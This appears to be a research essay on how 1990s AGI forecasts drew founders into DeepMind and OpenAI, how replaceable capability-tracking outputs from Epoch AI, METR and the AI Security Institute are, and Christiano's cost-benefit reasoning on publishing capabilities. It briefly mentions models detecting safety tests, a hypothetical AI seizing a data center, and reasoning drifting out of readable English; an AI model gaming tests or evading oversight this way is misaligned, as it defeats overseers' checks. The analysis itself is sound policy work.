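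## Asking whom a forecast draws into building AI

AI companies spend investors' money on researchers as well as chips, and a forecast may influence who becomes a researcher. That effect is slow to appear, since a student who reads a forecast may not run a laboratory for ten or twenty years. Most of today's progress-monitoring organizations are too young for anyone to check whether they have had this effect. The longest record comes from three writers who predicted in the 1990s that machines would soon match or surpass human intelligence, and whose readers have had time to build careers.

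### Three forecasts from the 1990s

The singularity is the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and start to improve themselves, after which nobody can foresee what happens. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did much to popularize the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also meant the forecast as a warning, and in the abstract he asks whether people can avoid such progress and, if they can't, how they might survive it.

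In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. Because the brain is 100,000 times larger than the retina, he multiplied that figure by 100,000 to get 100 trillion. Extending past trends, he predicted that cheap machines would reach that power in the 2020s. He expected AI to keep pace, since its performance had tended to improve as fast as researchers got better hardware.

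The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the widest audience. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. In his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalls that the prediction alarmed people at Stanford enough that they held an international conference about it.

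All three writers projected a hardware trend forward, much as Sequoia Capital later did with METR's trend, so their effect on readers is relevant to organizations that publish trend data now.

### How a forecast sent Shane Legg back to university

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given the clearest first-hand account of a forecast that changed a career. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with Patel, he says he formed his view of AI around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's book, which convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use more of each more valuable, so people would have more reason to look for them. Any success would then make computing power and data more valuable and attract more investment. He expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train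 a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

Legg was a software engineer when he made this prediction. According to TIME, he took it seriously enough to return to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland. His thesis was called "Machine Super Intelligence".

Legg's blog shows that he held the forecast before he had a company to promote. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his estimates, with a 90% chance of its arrival between 2018 and 2036. He noted that a desktop computer with two good graphics cards could already do about 10 trillion operations a second, roughly a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He also wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for the last ten years, which dates the prediction to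 about 1999, slightly earlier than his later account does. Kurzweil may therefore have strengthened a belief that Legg already had.

Legg was worried as well as enthusiastic. In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman, who later became research director of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, noted that the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum strongly disagreed with these dates. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." Two months earlier, Legg had given a talk on machine superintelligence to about 50 people in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports that the talk ended with a vision of the early 2020s called "the Halloween Scenario". The following year Legg helped found a company to build the technology.

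He then used the forecast to choose staff. He told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and how dangerous it might be, to see how comfortable they were with an idea many people found "completely bonkers." An applicant who had already read Kurzweil or Vinge presumably had an advantage.

### DeepMind's first investor

A forecast doesn't seem to have drawn Demis Hassabis, who became DeepMind's chief executive, into building AI. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* traces his plans back to 1997, when he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human at Go. Kurzweil's book came out two years later. Sebastian Mallaby, his biographer, told Mounk that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety.

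But people who believed in the singularity helped Hassabis find money. In August 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference organized by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was already warning that superintelligent machines could be disastrous. Hodson writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Hassabis refused to speak to Hodson, who relied on other sources, most of them anonymous. Hassabis later told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023, *Ego, fear and money*) that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and had counted on their shared love of chess.

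Metz and colleagues report that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) confirm that their institute introduced DeepMind's founders to the company's first major funder, and they list this among the effects they now regard with "ambivalence or regret". Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

Thiel did not share the institute's fears. At the 2009 summit he had said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long, because he thought the economy needed new technology. The institute's events brought together an investor who wanted AGI sooner and a team that wanted to build it.

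The introduction probably mattered a good deal to DeepMind. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that "finding initial funding for this was very hard". It may have mattered less to AI as a whole. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and mainstream. If so, Hassabis could probably have found other backers about two years later without the institute's help, though DeepMind's own early work may have been part of why investors had become more interested.

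### Warnings that led to OpenAI

Hassabis also attracted money by describing the danger of AI. Around 2012 he had lunch with Elon Musk, who said he wanted to colonize Mars to escape threats on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. TIME's *The Control Key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, says Musk decided Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

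Musk went on to argue about AI with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Metz and colleagues, the decisive quarrel took place at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Page called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, and the dinner led to OpenAI. The timing is uncertain, because Isaacson places a similar quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). A quarrel two years before the dinner would be a much weaker explanation for it. Metz and colleagues also describe another motive, Musk's anger at having lost DeepMind to Google.

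On February 3, 2023, Altman wrote in a post that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman has first-hand knowledge of that decision, but he may not have been entirely serious. Yudkowsky had been publicly hostile to OpenAI's work and later said he had cried at night after its creation. Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, a remark that *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests could have been trolling. The post could still be true even if Altman wrote it to annoy Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's own book supports the part about DeepMind. For OpenAI, though, Altman didn't explain in the post how Yudkowsky influenced the decision or what the founders would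 have done without him.

A warning about AI could draw people into building it. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is both dangerous and certain to arrive may conclude that careful people should build it first. Metz and colleagues say that DeepMind's founders believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, intending to build AI under tighter controls. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, launched xAI in 2023 and called it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). All these founders had commercial or personal motives too. But if fear of someone else's AI contributed to the founding of each company, the warnings added competitors, which can make a race more dangerous.

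### Would they have built AI anyway?

Founders' stories overstate the effect of forecasts, because journalists interview the readers who started AI companies and ignore the far larger number who did something else. In a hypothetical comparison, two groups of 1,000 computer science students are alike except that one group reads a book by Kurzweil. If 20 of the readers and 15 of the others go into AI research, the book accounts for five careers, even though all 20 readers may later say that it inspired them. Real readers also differ from non-readers to begin with, since people who already want to work on AI are more likely to buy a book about it.

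Geoffrey Hinton's career is the best counterexample. He was already championing neural networks, the approach that today's AI uses, when Robert Wright interviewed him for an article published in 1984, nine years before Vinge's lecture (extract from Wright's book, Fortune, 2026). Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, dismissed predictions like Legg's until 2023, and Legg told TIME that both had thought him "pretty crazy".

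In 2012 Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognize objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton then held an auction, which he stopped at $44 million because all three wanted to work for Google. Companies competed for these researchers because their method worked, and no bidder needed to believe in a singularity to see its value.

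Legg told Patel he thinks DeepMind has "accelerated capabilities," but added that many of the same things would have happened soon anyway. He pointed out that ImageNet, the collection of labeled pictures behind Hinton's result, did a great deal to attract investment, and that DeepMind had no part in it. Legg has an obvious reason to play down his company's responsibility, but Hinton's career supports his argument.

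On this evidence, forecasts affected who led the early laboratories and when they opened. The link is clearest for Legg, strong for DeepMind's first funding, and plausible but poorly documented for OpenAI. The case that AI would have stalled without Vinge, Kurzweil or Yudkowsky is much weaker, because people who didn't believe such forecasts did the crucial technical work.

### The people who went into safety

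The same ideas also drew people into making AI safe, starting with Yudkowsky. He set out to build superintelligence in 2000, realized in 2001 that it wouldn't necessarily be friendly, and by 2003 had concluded that making it friendly would be hard. His institute mostly held workshops and housed a few researchers for its first two decades, but his influence went well beyond it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that many of his friends, and a surprising number of his enemies, credit him as an inspiration.

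Legg also counts on this side, because he led DeepMind's technical safety team. He told Patel that the team was hard to staff. DeepMind made its first safety hire around 2013, and that person agreed only to part-time work because he feared that giving up all other AI research would damage his career. Legg thinks that having a safety group at the first AGI company gave the subject some credibility. That seems right, but DeepMind had been building AI for about three years before it made its first safety hire.

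Forecasts may produce more builders than safety researchers because going into safety requires more of a reader. Someone who goes into building AI only has to believe that powerful AI is possible soon and find it exciting. A safety researcher must also believe that it is dangerous, think that research can help, and find someone who will pay for the work. Ben Goertzel, who once employed Legg, believed that powerful AI was possible soon, and he was trying to build AGI while advising the Singularity Institute. But he rejected the institute's central warning about AI's dangers in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010).

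The imbalance should be smaller now, because a student persuaded of the danger can apply for full-time safety jobs that didn't exist in 2010. An organization can reduce it further by putting evidence about risks next to the dates it forecasts. It can't remove the imbalance entirely, because some people will know the arguments about risk well and still disagree, as Goertzel did with the institute's.

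### Recruitment in 2026

In 2009 Legg wrote that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers because they feared other academics would think them cranks. At that time, a talented programmer could learn from a forecast about a goal that almost nobody else took seriously. In June 2026 Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Business students now hear this from the head of a leading laboratory, and most of them have used a chatbot, so they don't need to read a forecast to learn that AI is a promising career.

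Each recruit also makes less difference in a larger field. If a forecast persuaded ten people to build AI, they would increase a workforce of 200 by 5%, but a workforce of 100,000 by only 0.01%. These numbers are invented, and they treat everyone as equally important, although founders matter more than most. But even a founder makes less difference now, because a new laboratory would compete with several that already have chips, customers and staff, whereas Legg and Hassabis had almost no competitors.

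Forecasts could still have a large effect on when people make decisions. A student who expects AGI in 2045 can finish a doctorate before joining a laboratory, while one who expects it in 2029 may leave to join one this year. The 2029 forecast could also persuade an engineer to move from a laboratory into safety work while there is still time. To learn which happens more often, an organization could ask a few hundred students and engineers what they plan to do and when they expect powerful AI, send a new forecast to a random half, and compare what the two halves do over several years. The study would work best with an unpublished forecast, because most of the other half would probably come across a famous one anyway.

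## Estimating what would be known without the organization

Legg said that much of what DeepMind did would have happened soon anyway. A progress-monitoring organization can make the same argument about its charts. If someone else would have published the same facts, the organization deserves less blame for any resulting harm and less credit for any resulting good. Replaceability is how much of the same information someone else would have supplied, how soon, and to whom.

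An evaluator can estimate what would be known without the organization by considering its outputs one at a time. For each output, the evaluator can identify the closest substitute and record who owns it, how much later it would have supplied the information, how good that information would have been, and who would have seen it. The substitute needs to be specific because nobody can check a claim that "somebody" would have done the work.

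Today's suppliers can be a misleading guide to what would be known without the organization. An apparent substitute may depend on the organization's data and would lose access to it. There may also be no rival only because the organization gives its work away, and one might appear if it stopped.

### Five outputs and their substitutes

The delays and the judgments of quality in this table are rough estimates.

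| Output | Closest substitute | Delay | Quality | Owner | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases of models and compute | Commercial analysts | Weeks to months | Good on chips and data centers, patchier on models | Private firms | Paying clients |
| Benchmark comparisons | Artificial Analysis | Days | Similar | A company | Developers and businesses |
| METR's time horizon | AI Security Institute's cyber time horizon | About three months | Narrower, with a similar trend | British government | Government first, then everyone |
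| Scenario forecasts | Other scenarios | None for the dates, but the story may never appear | Depends on the author | Individuals and small groups | General public |
| Expert surveys | Other expert panels, Metaculus | Months | Similar for new questions | Mostly nonprofits | Funders, officials and the public |

The first row omits an obvious candidate, the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. Those counts come from Epoch AI's list as it stood on February 12, 2026, and the report's charts of training compute also use Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI and the AI Index also worked together in 2024 and 2025 on a joint report about the cost of AI development. Treating the two as independent sources counts the same data twice.

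Stanford could easily draw up its own list of models. Estimating their training compute would be harder, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. Epoch AI has methods for estimating the missing figures. Commercial analysts have a reason to do similar work on chips and data centers, because they can sell the results to investors. If Epoch AI closed, a journalist or a small country's AI office could lose access to much of this information, while a hedge fund could probably still buy most of it.

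Benchmark comparisons are the easiest output to replace. Developers publish their own scores when they release a model. They have a reputation for choosing tests that flatter it, but Artificial Analysis also tests models as a business. Fewer replacements existed in 2023, when Open Philanthropy invited proposals for new benchmarks and found that "almost no existing benchmarks" were meant to measure progress towards extreme capabilities, such as greatly speeding up AI research. Building such a test then made more difference, good or bad, than adding another does today.

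METR's time horizon has a fairly close substitute in the AI Security Institute's horizon for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. The institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. A reader who had only the institute's cybersecurity figure would therefore have got METR's trend nearly right in February 2026. Three months earlier, that reader would have had the institute's previous estimate of 8 months.

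The institute is already a better source than METR for some models. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it can't promise to cover every release. In the summer of 2026, METR still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which the institute had tested by May.

But METR introduced the time horizon, and the institute might have chosen a different measure without that example. The institute also made its 4.7-month estimate internally in February but didn't publish it until May, so the public got it three months after the government. METR also tests some models before their release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release that month. Only other bodies that developers trust with early access could replace that work, and the institute is one of the few.

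Outsiders can also try to predict METR's numbers from other benchmarks. In February 2026 one forum contributor fitted METR's past time horizons to models' scores on other tests, adjusted the result by judgment, and predicted 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's own estimate is about 12 hours. METR has revised its own figures by larger percentages than that gap. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The prediction was therefore respectable, but the method can't replace METR because it needs METR's earlier results.

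A scenario's dates are much easier to replace than its story. Aschenbrenner had called AGI by 2027 plausible in *Situational Awareness*, ten months before *AI 2027* came out. But nobody else would have written the same story as *AI 2027*, and critics blame that story for encouraging a race. Sevilla has said that both works rely heavily on Epoch AI's work, though he disagrees with their perspectives. Without Epoch's work, both would probably have reached similar conclusions with rougher numbers, because Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team had strong views of their own about where AI was going.

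If AI Impacts stopped running its surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute or Metaculus could still tell a minister what forecasters expect now. But nobody can go back to 2016 and survey researchers, so a long series of surveys is harder to replace than any single round.

Some of these substitutes also share a funder. *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM Benchmarks and Forecasting* describes Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals for benchmarks and other work, including collecting experts' forecasts. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Epoch AI's largest donor and gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. If the funder lost interest in the subject, an organization and its replacements could run short of money at the same time, but if it lost confidence in only one of them, it could pay another to take over the work.

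### What insiders already know

A laboratory's staff usually learn what a new model can do before anyone outside. A chart OpenAI published shows its researchers' spending on AI rising steeply from late July 2026. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) guesses that this is when they got GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September. If he is right, the researchers had been using it for more than a month before an evaluator without special access could start testing it.

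In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that publishing such information "disproportionately informs people outside of the field". He wrote that people who work with language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, and that those pushing hardest for faster progress are the least sensitive to published results. Christiano helped set up the team that became METR, so he has a stake in this argument.

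Christiano's evidence includes the history of chain of thought, a technique in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model, so they didn't need an outside evaluator to tell them about it. But Christiano also says that the technique didn't spread widely at first, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because it didn't yet work very well. A clear published evaluation might have helped it spread, even though several people had already found it. Developers also know much less about their rivals' unreleased models than about their own.

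Some facts can come only from a developer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point about AI's effect on AI research, which public benchmarks can't reveal. Anthropic has started to publish its own figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

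This figure is a poor substitute for an independent one, even if it is accurate. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it can change the measure or stop publishing it. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, calls the share of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes what work a company does. If engineers ask Claude to build a hundred small tools they would not otherwise have written, Claude's share rises even though the main project may not move any faster.

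OpenAI agrees that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the laboratories, but it based its claim to have built an automated "research intern" on its own measurements. Developers do seem to value outside measurements, since Anthropic's report uses METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview alongside internal data.

The gap may be even wider for forecasts. A post on Redwood Research's blog suggests that Anthropic might have its own model of future progress that differs substantially from the public ones. If so, Anthropic would learn little from a public forecast, while a legislator might have no better source.

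### Twelve months for policymakers, one month for laboratories

If a substitute would have given every reader the same information on the same day, the organization's publication makes no difference. If the substitute would have appeared one year later rather than two, the harm and the benefit of publishing are both roughly half as large. An organization that tells critics the information would have come out anyway therefore can't claim the full benefit when it applies for grants.

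The balance changes when some readers would have waited longer than others. If a publication informs policymakers $m_p$ months earlier and laboratories $m_l$ months earlier, then

$$\text{net benefit} = b\,m_p - h\,m_l$$

where $b$ is the good done by each extra month of warning for policymakers and $h$ is the harm done by each extra month for laboratories. Suppose $b$ is 1 point and $h$ is 3, so that a month is three times as harmful in a laboratory's hands as it is useful in a policymaker's.

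| Who learns how much earlier | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers 12 months, laboratories 1 month | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| Policymakers 1 month, laboratories 12 months | 1 | 36 | −35 |

In the first row, publication does net good unless knowing a month earlier is more than 12 times as harmful for laboratories as it is useful for policymakers. In the second row, it does net harm unless the benefit per month is more than 12 times the harm. Someone who has no idea what $b$ and $h$ are can therefore still learn a good deal from the two delays.

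A substitute that halves both delays in the first row also halves the net benefit of publication, to +4.5, but publication is still worthwhile. A substitute that reaches only one group can raise the net benefit or make it negative. If a commercial analyst would have sold the same facts to the laboratories immediately, publication does no harm through them and the net benefit rises to +12. If a government institute would have briefed the policymakers privately, they gain nothing from publication and the net benefit falls to −3.

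Something like that private briefing happened in Britain. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models since November 2023. It at first shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the institute's first public overview to December 18, 2025. For two years, British officials and AI companies had a source that voters, opposition politicians and most foreign governments lacked. METR's chart probably made more difference to those outsiders than to the British officials responsible for AI.

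Simple charts of results probably belong nearer the first row. A detailed account of why AI agents fail could belong in the second, because it might save a laboratory's engineers months of work and few legislators would read it. An organization could check by asking some readers in each group when and where they first learned a particular fact. The formula values every month equally, which is too simple for real decisions. A warning that arrives the day after a vote may be useless for that decision, even if it came months before the substitute would have.

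### The excuse that someone else would do it

People can use "someone else would do it" to excuse almost anything, and AI developers use a version of it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads. Every laboratory can make this argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

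The procedure above rules out the most careless uses of the excuse because it requires a named substitute, a delay and an audience, but it doesn't cover groups whose members are each other's substitutes. Suppose three nonprofits each have a dataset showing where AI agents go wrong. Each expects the other two to publish, concludes that its own release will make no difference, and publishes. Each was right about the others, but if all three had held back, developers would have had to do the work themselves, so together the nonprofits caused whatever acceleration followed. A commenter on Christiano's essay warned that laboratories might follow the same pattern, each building something dangerous because it expected the others to.

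A better test is whether the information would still be available if everyone who relies on the excuse stopped publishing. Artificial Analysis would go on ranking models because its business depends on it, so a nonprofit that publishes similar rankings can fairly say that others would supply them. But each of the three nonprofits is counting on the other two to release similar data, so the excuse doesn't hold for their datasets. They could agree to hold the datasets back, and if one funder supports all three, it could treat the releases as a single decision. Anthropic proposes a similar solution for laboratories, a verifiable slowdown or pause joined by several of them in several countries, which should be much harder to agree on than a deal among three nonprofits.

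## Weighing better preparation against faster progress

Even an evaluator who knew exactly how much sooner policymakers and laboratories would learn something from a publication would still have to weigh the benefit of the warning against the harm of faster progress. Paul Christiano attempted this in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. The team that later became METR had asked him to explain publicly why he was urging it to share more. He warned that the essay wasn't a complete or convincing case and presented its numbers as guesses.

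### Christiano's premises

Christiano claims that people take too few precautions when they underestimate AI. A laboratory decides how well to guard a model partly by considering what a thief could do with it, so staff who think the model is weak will guard it badly. They may also trust a safety test without realizing that the model can detect that it is being tested. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

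He also argues that policy responds to capabilities that people can see. He expected information about capabilities to do more to shape policy than to attract investment or researchers, unless a dramatic accident came first, such as an AI system taking over a data center.

Christiano thinks AI developers have little to learn from published results. The most eager developers were also pushing so hard that they had begun to run short of chips, money and trained scientists, so making them more eager would do little to speed up progress.

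Christiano's last premise is that early investment makes later growth harder. If laboratories buy every available chip today, they can train bigger models next year. They then have to wait for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make more chips before the next increase, and they need new factories for the one after that. He thinks the world would be safer if somebody had spent $250 million to train GPT-4 in 2012, because further growth from there would have been slow, very expensive and easier to regulate.

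### The cost of one day

The time that people regain later in this way is the clawback. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023, by improving AI agents, would give back half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will then be able to study dangerous failures directly. These two guesses fit into a formula:

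$$\text{net loss per day of acceleration} = 1 - (\text{clawback} \times \text{relative value of later time})$$

The 1 is the day of preparation that people lose now. Suppose a publication causes a model to arrive on March 1 instead of March 11. If the clawback is 0.5, powerful AI arrives only five days early. People have ten fewer days to prepare before the March model, but five more days between that model and powerful AI. If each of those five days is worth two of the earlier ones, the gain offsets the loss.

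| Clawback | Value of a later day | Net loss per day of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −1 (a gain of 1) |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| −0.2 | 2 | 1.4 |

The first row uses Christiano's guesses. The 4 in the second row is based on his view of policy work. He thought a day of it in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected "multiple further doublings". Two more doublings would make a later day worth four days in 2023.

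A clawback of 0.2 would suit a field that already has plenty of money, where early spending has few easy improvements left to use up. The clawback can also be negative. Christiano points out that it must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI one day closer, so if it is positive for neglected kinds of work, it must be negative for heavily funded ones. He put improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power "well below 0", presumably because a new chip factory keeps speeding up progress for years.

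Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times larger than the harms of acceleration. This ratio can't come straight from the first row, where acceleration does no harm. He thinks more investment now is harmful, though much less than people fear, so he must have had some small harm in mind.

His ratio is sensitive to the size of that loss. Suppose he had in mind a net loss of 0.2 per day and benefits five times as large, or 1. A true loss of 0.6 would reduce the ratio to 1.7, and a loss of 1.4 would reduce it to 0.7, at which point publishing does net harm. If his ratio had started at ten, publishing would still be worthwhile in both cases, but only narrowly in the second.

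### How AI agents turned out

Another reason Christiano didn't worry much about speeding up agents was that he expected developers to build them from steps that people could read and check. He thought this would make them safer than a larger model that produced answers by a hidden process.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He expected developers to train agents end to end, by reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, and thought this would make the agents very hard to audit. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked.

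Habryka was closer to right about training. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Christiano was closer on how the agents would think. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that models were still not very good at reasoning "except for out loud in English", so people could mostly see what they were doing. But she added that reinforcement learning pushes models away from ordinary English, and she had already noticed odd shorthand and broken sentences in examples OpenAI published.

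This doesn't undermine Christiano's case for sharing information, because he offered the safety of agents as a separate argument. Habryka thought sharing was probably still good overall. Christiano's clawback estimate of 0.5 is more doubtful, because it was a guess about agents in particular. He was picturing companies that spent billions on larger models and only millions on agents, which would leave many easy improvements for early spending to use up. Agents are now among the main products that leading developers compete on, and four companies planned up to $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. By Christiano's own rule that heavily funded work has a low or negative clawback, 0.5 is now too high.

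### AI that speeds up AI research

A clawback also depends on diminishing returns, and AI's growing role in research may weaken them. If a better model helps build the next one, a day gained now could lead to more days gained later. Christiano rejected this argument in 2023, saying that his own analysis and the previous ten years of AI both suggested the opposite.

The best new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found progress there running at about twice its earlier pace. According to thezvi, METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This counts against a large clawback, but it comes from one company. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says much of the redacted evidence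 had several plausible interpretations.

Christiano expected AI systems to do a large share of the thinking eventually, but he argued that the effects on his calculation would cancel out. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the work that would have given back half a day gives back only a quarter. But people also get twice as much done in each later day, so each of those days is worth 4 instead of 2. Since 0.25 × 4 is still 1, the net loss is still zero.

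The effects cancel only if AI speeds up preparation as much as it speeds up the building of AI. If it doubles the pace of building but doesn't speed up preparation, a later day is still worth 2, and the net loss is 1 − (0.25 × 2), or 0.5. Safety researchers can use the same AI systems as everyone else, so some of their work has probably sped up too, but legislatures still have to hold hearings, negotiate and vote.

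### Whether builders pay attention

Auto-GPT is evidence against the premise that builders are insensitive to published information. The program, released in 2023, let a language model pursue a goal through steps it planned itself. Its developer told METR, then called ARC Evals, that a description of METR's tests in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 had inspired him. ARC Evals thought somebody would soon have built something similar anyway, since the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for such programs, had started independently before the description came out. So the tests probably had a small effect on progress.

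Anthropic clearly thinks its competitors would pay attention. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the details commercially sensitive, so safety wasn't the only motive.

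If McCandlish is right, Christiano's premise is too broad. It may hold for the headline figure, which METR was free to publish and which is of little use to engineers, but it probably fails for explanations of why a model got better. Christiano meant his argument to cover some of that material too, including qualitative accounts of what agents do well and badly, and small improvements to the agents' design.

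### How governments reacted

Public opinion has moved much as Christiano expected, but US law has not kept up. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He also cites figures showing that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voter backlash that gave Democrats large majorities in November 2026.

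President Trump opposes binding rules, though, and can veto them. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks Congress can still pass some measures popular in both parties, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft, and he expects the number of such measures to grow as concern rises.

It is hard to say how much of the public's concern comes from measurements of AI capability. Voters may be reacting to AI products they use, worries about their jobs, or accidents. METR's president testified in the Senate about incidents with AI agents, and Christiano had acknowledged that a serious enough incident could matter more than any measurement.

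The American case only partly supports placing a high value on later time. More people want action than in 2023, so a day's work on policy can achieve more. But officials also need the power to act. When a veto is likely, a day spent waiting for it to become less likely isn't worth two earlier days just because more people are worried.

The evidence makes acceleration look more harmful than in Christiano's first row. The clawback is probably lower than 0.5, and the value of later time is uncertain. But the harm from a publication also depends on how many days of acceleration it causes. If published trends raised AI spending by 1%, the spending path would move forward by about six days, and the loss would be roughly eight days of present preparation even under the worst row in the table. An organization could reasonably accept that loss to publish a warning that changed an important law, but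 not to publish a chart that changed nothing.

### The unilateralist's curse

Christiano thought small groups shouldn't take risks that most informed people oppose, but he believed most AI safety researchers agreed with him about sharing. His worry about acting against the majority is known as the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a step alone, whoever most overestimates its value will take it, so harmful steps happen too often.

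Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a simple model. Each actor wants to do good and estimates the value of a project with a random error, which has a standard deviation of 1. If the project's true value is −1, each actor has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it is good. If there are $N$ actors and any of them can go ahead alone, the chance that the harmful project happens is

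$$P = 1 - 0.84^N$$

The probability is 16% for one actor, about 50% for four and 58% for five. It rises even though none of them is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the most optimistic of five estimates is usually too high.

If the same five actors voted, and went ahead only when at least three of them thought the project was good, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58% to about 3%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that people should keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. The 3% figure assumes that the actors make independent errors. If all five read the same misleading briefing, they may all be wrong, and then a vote won't help.

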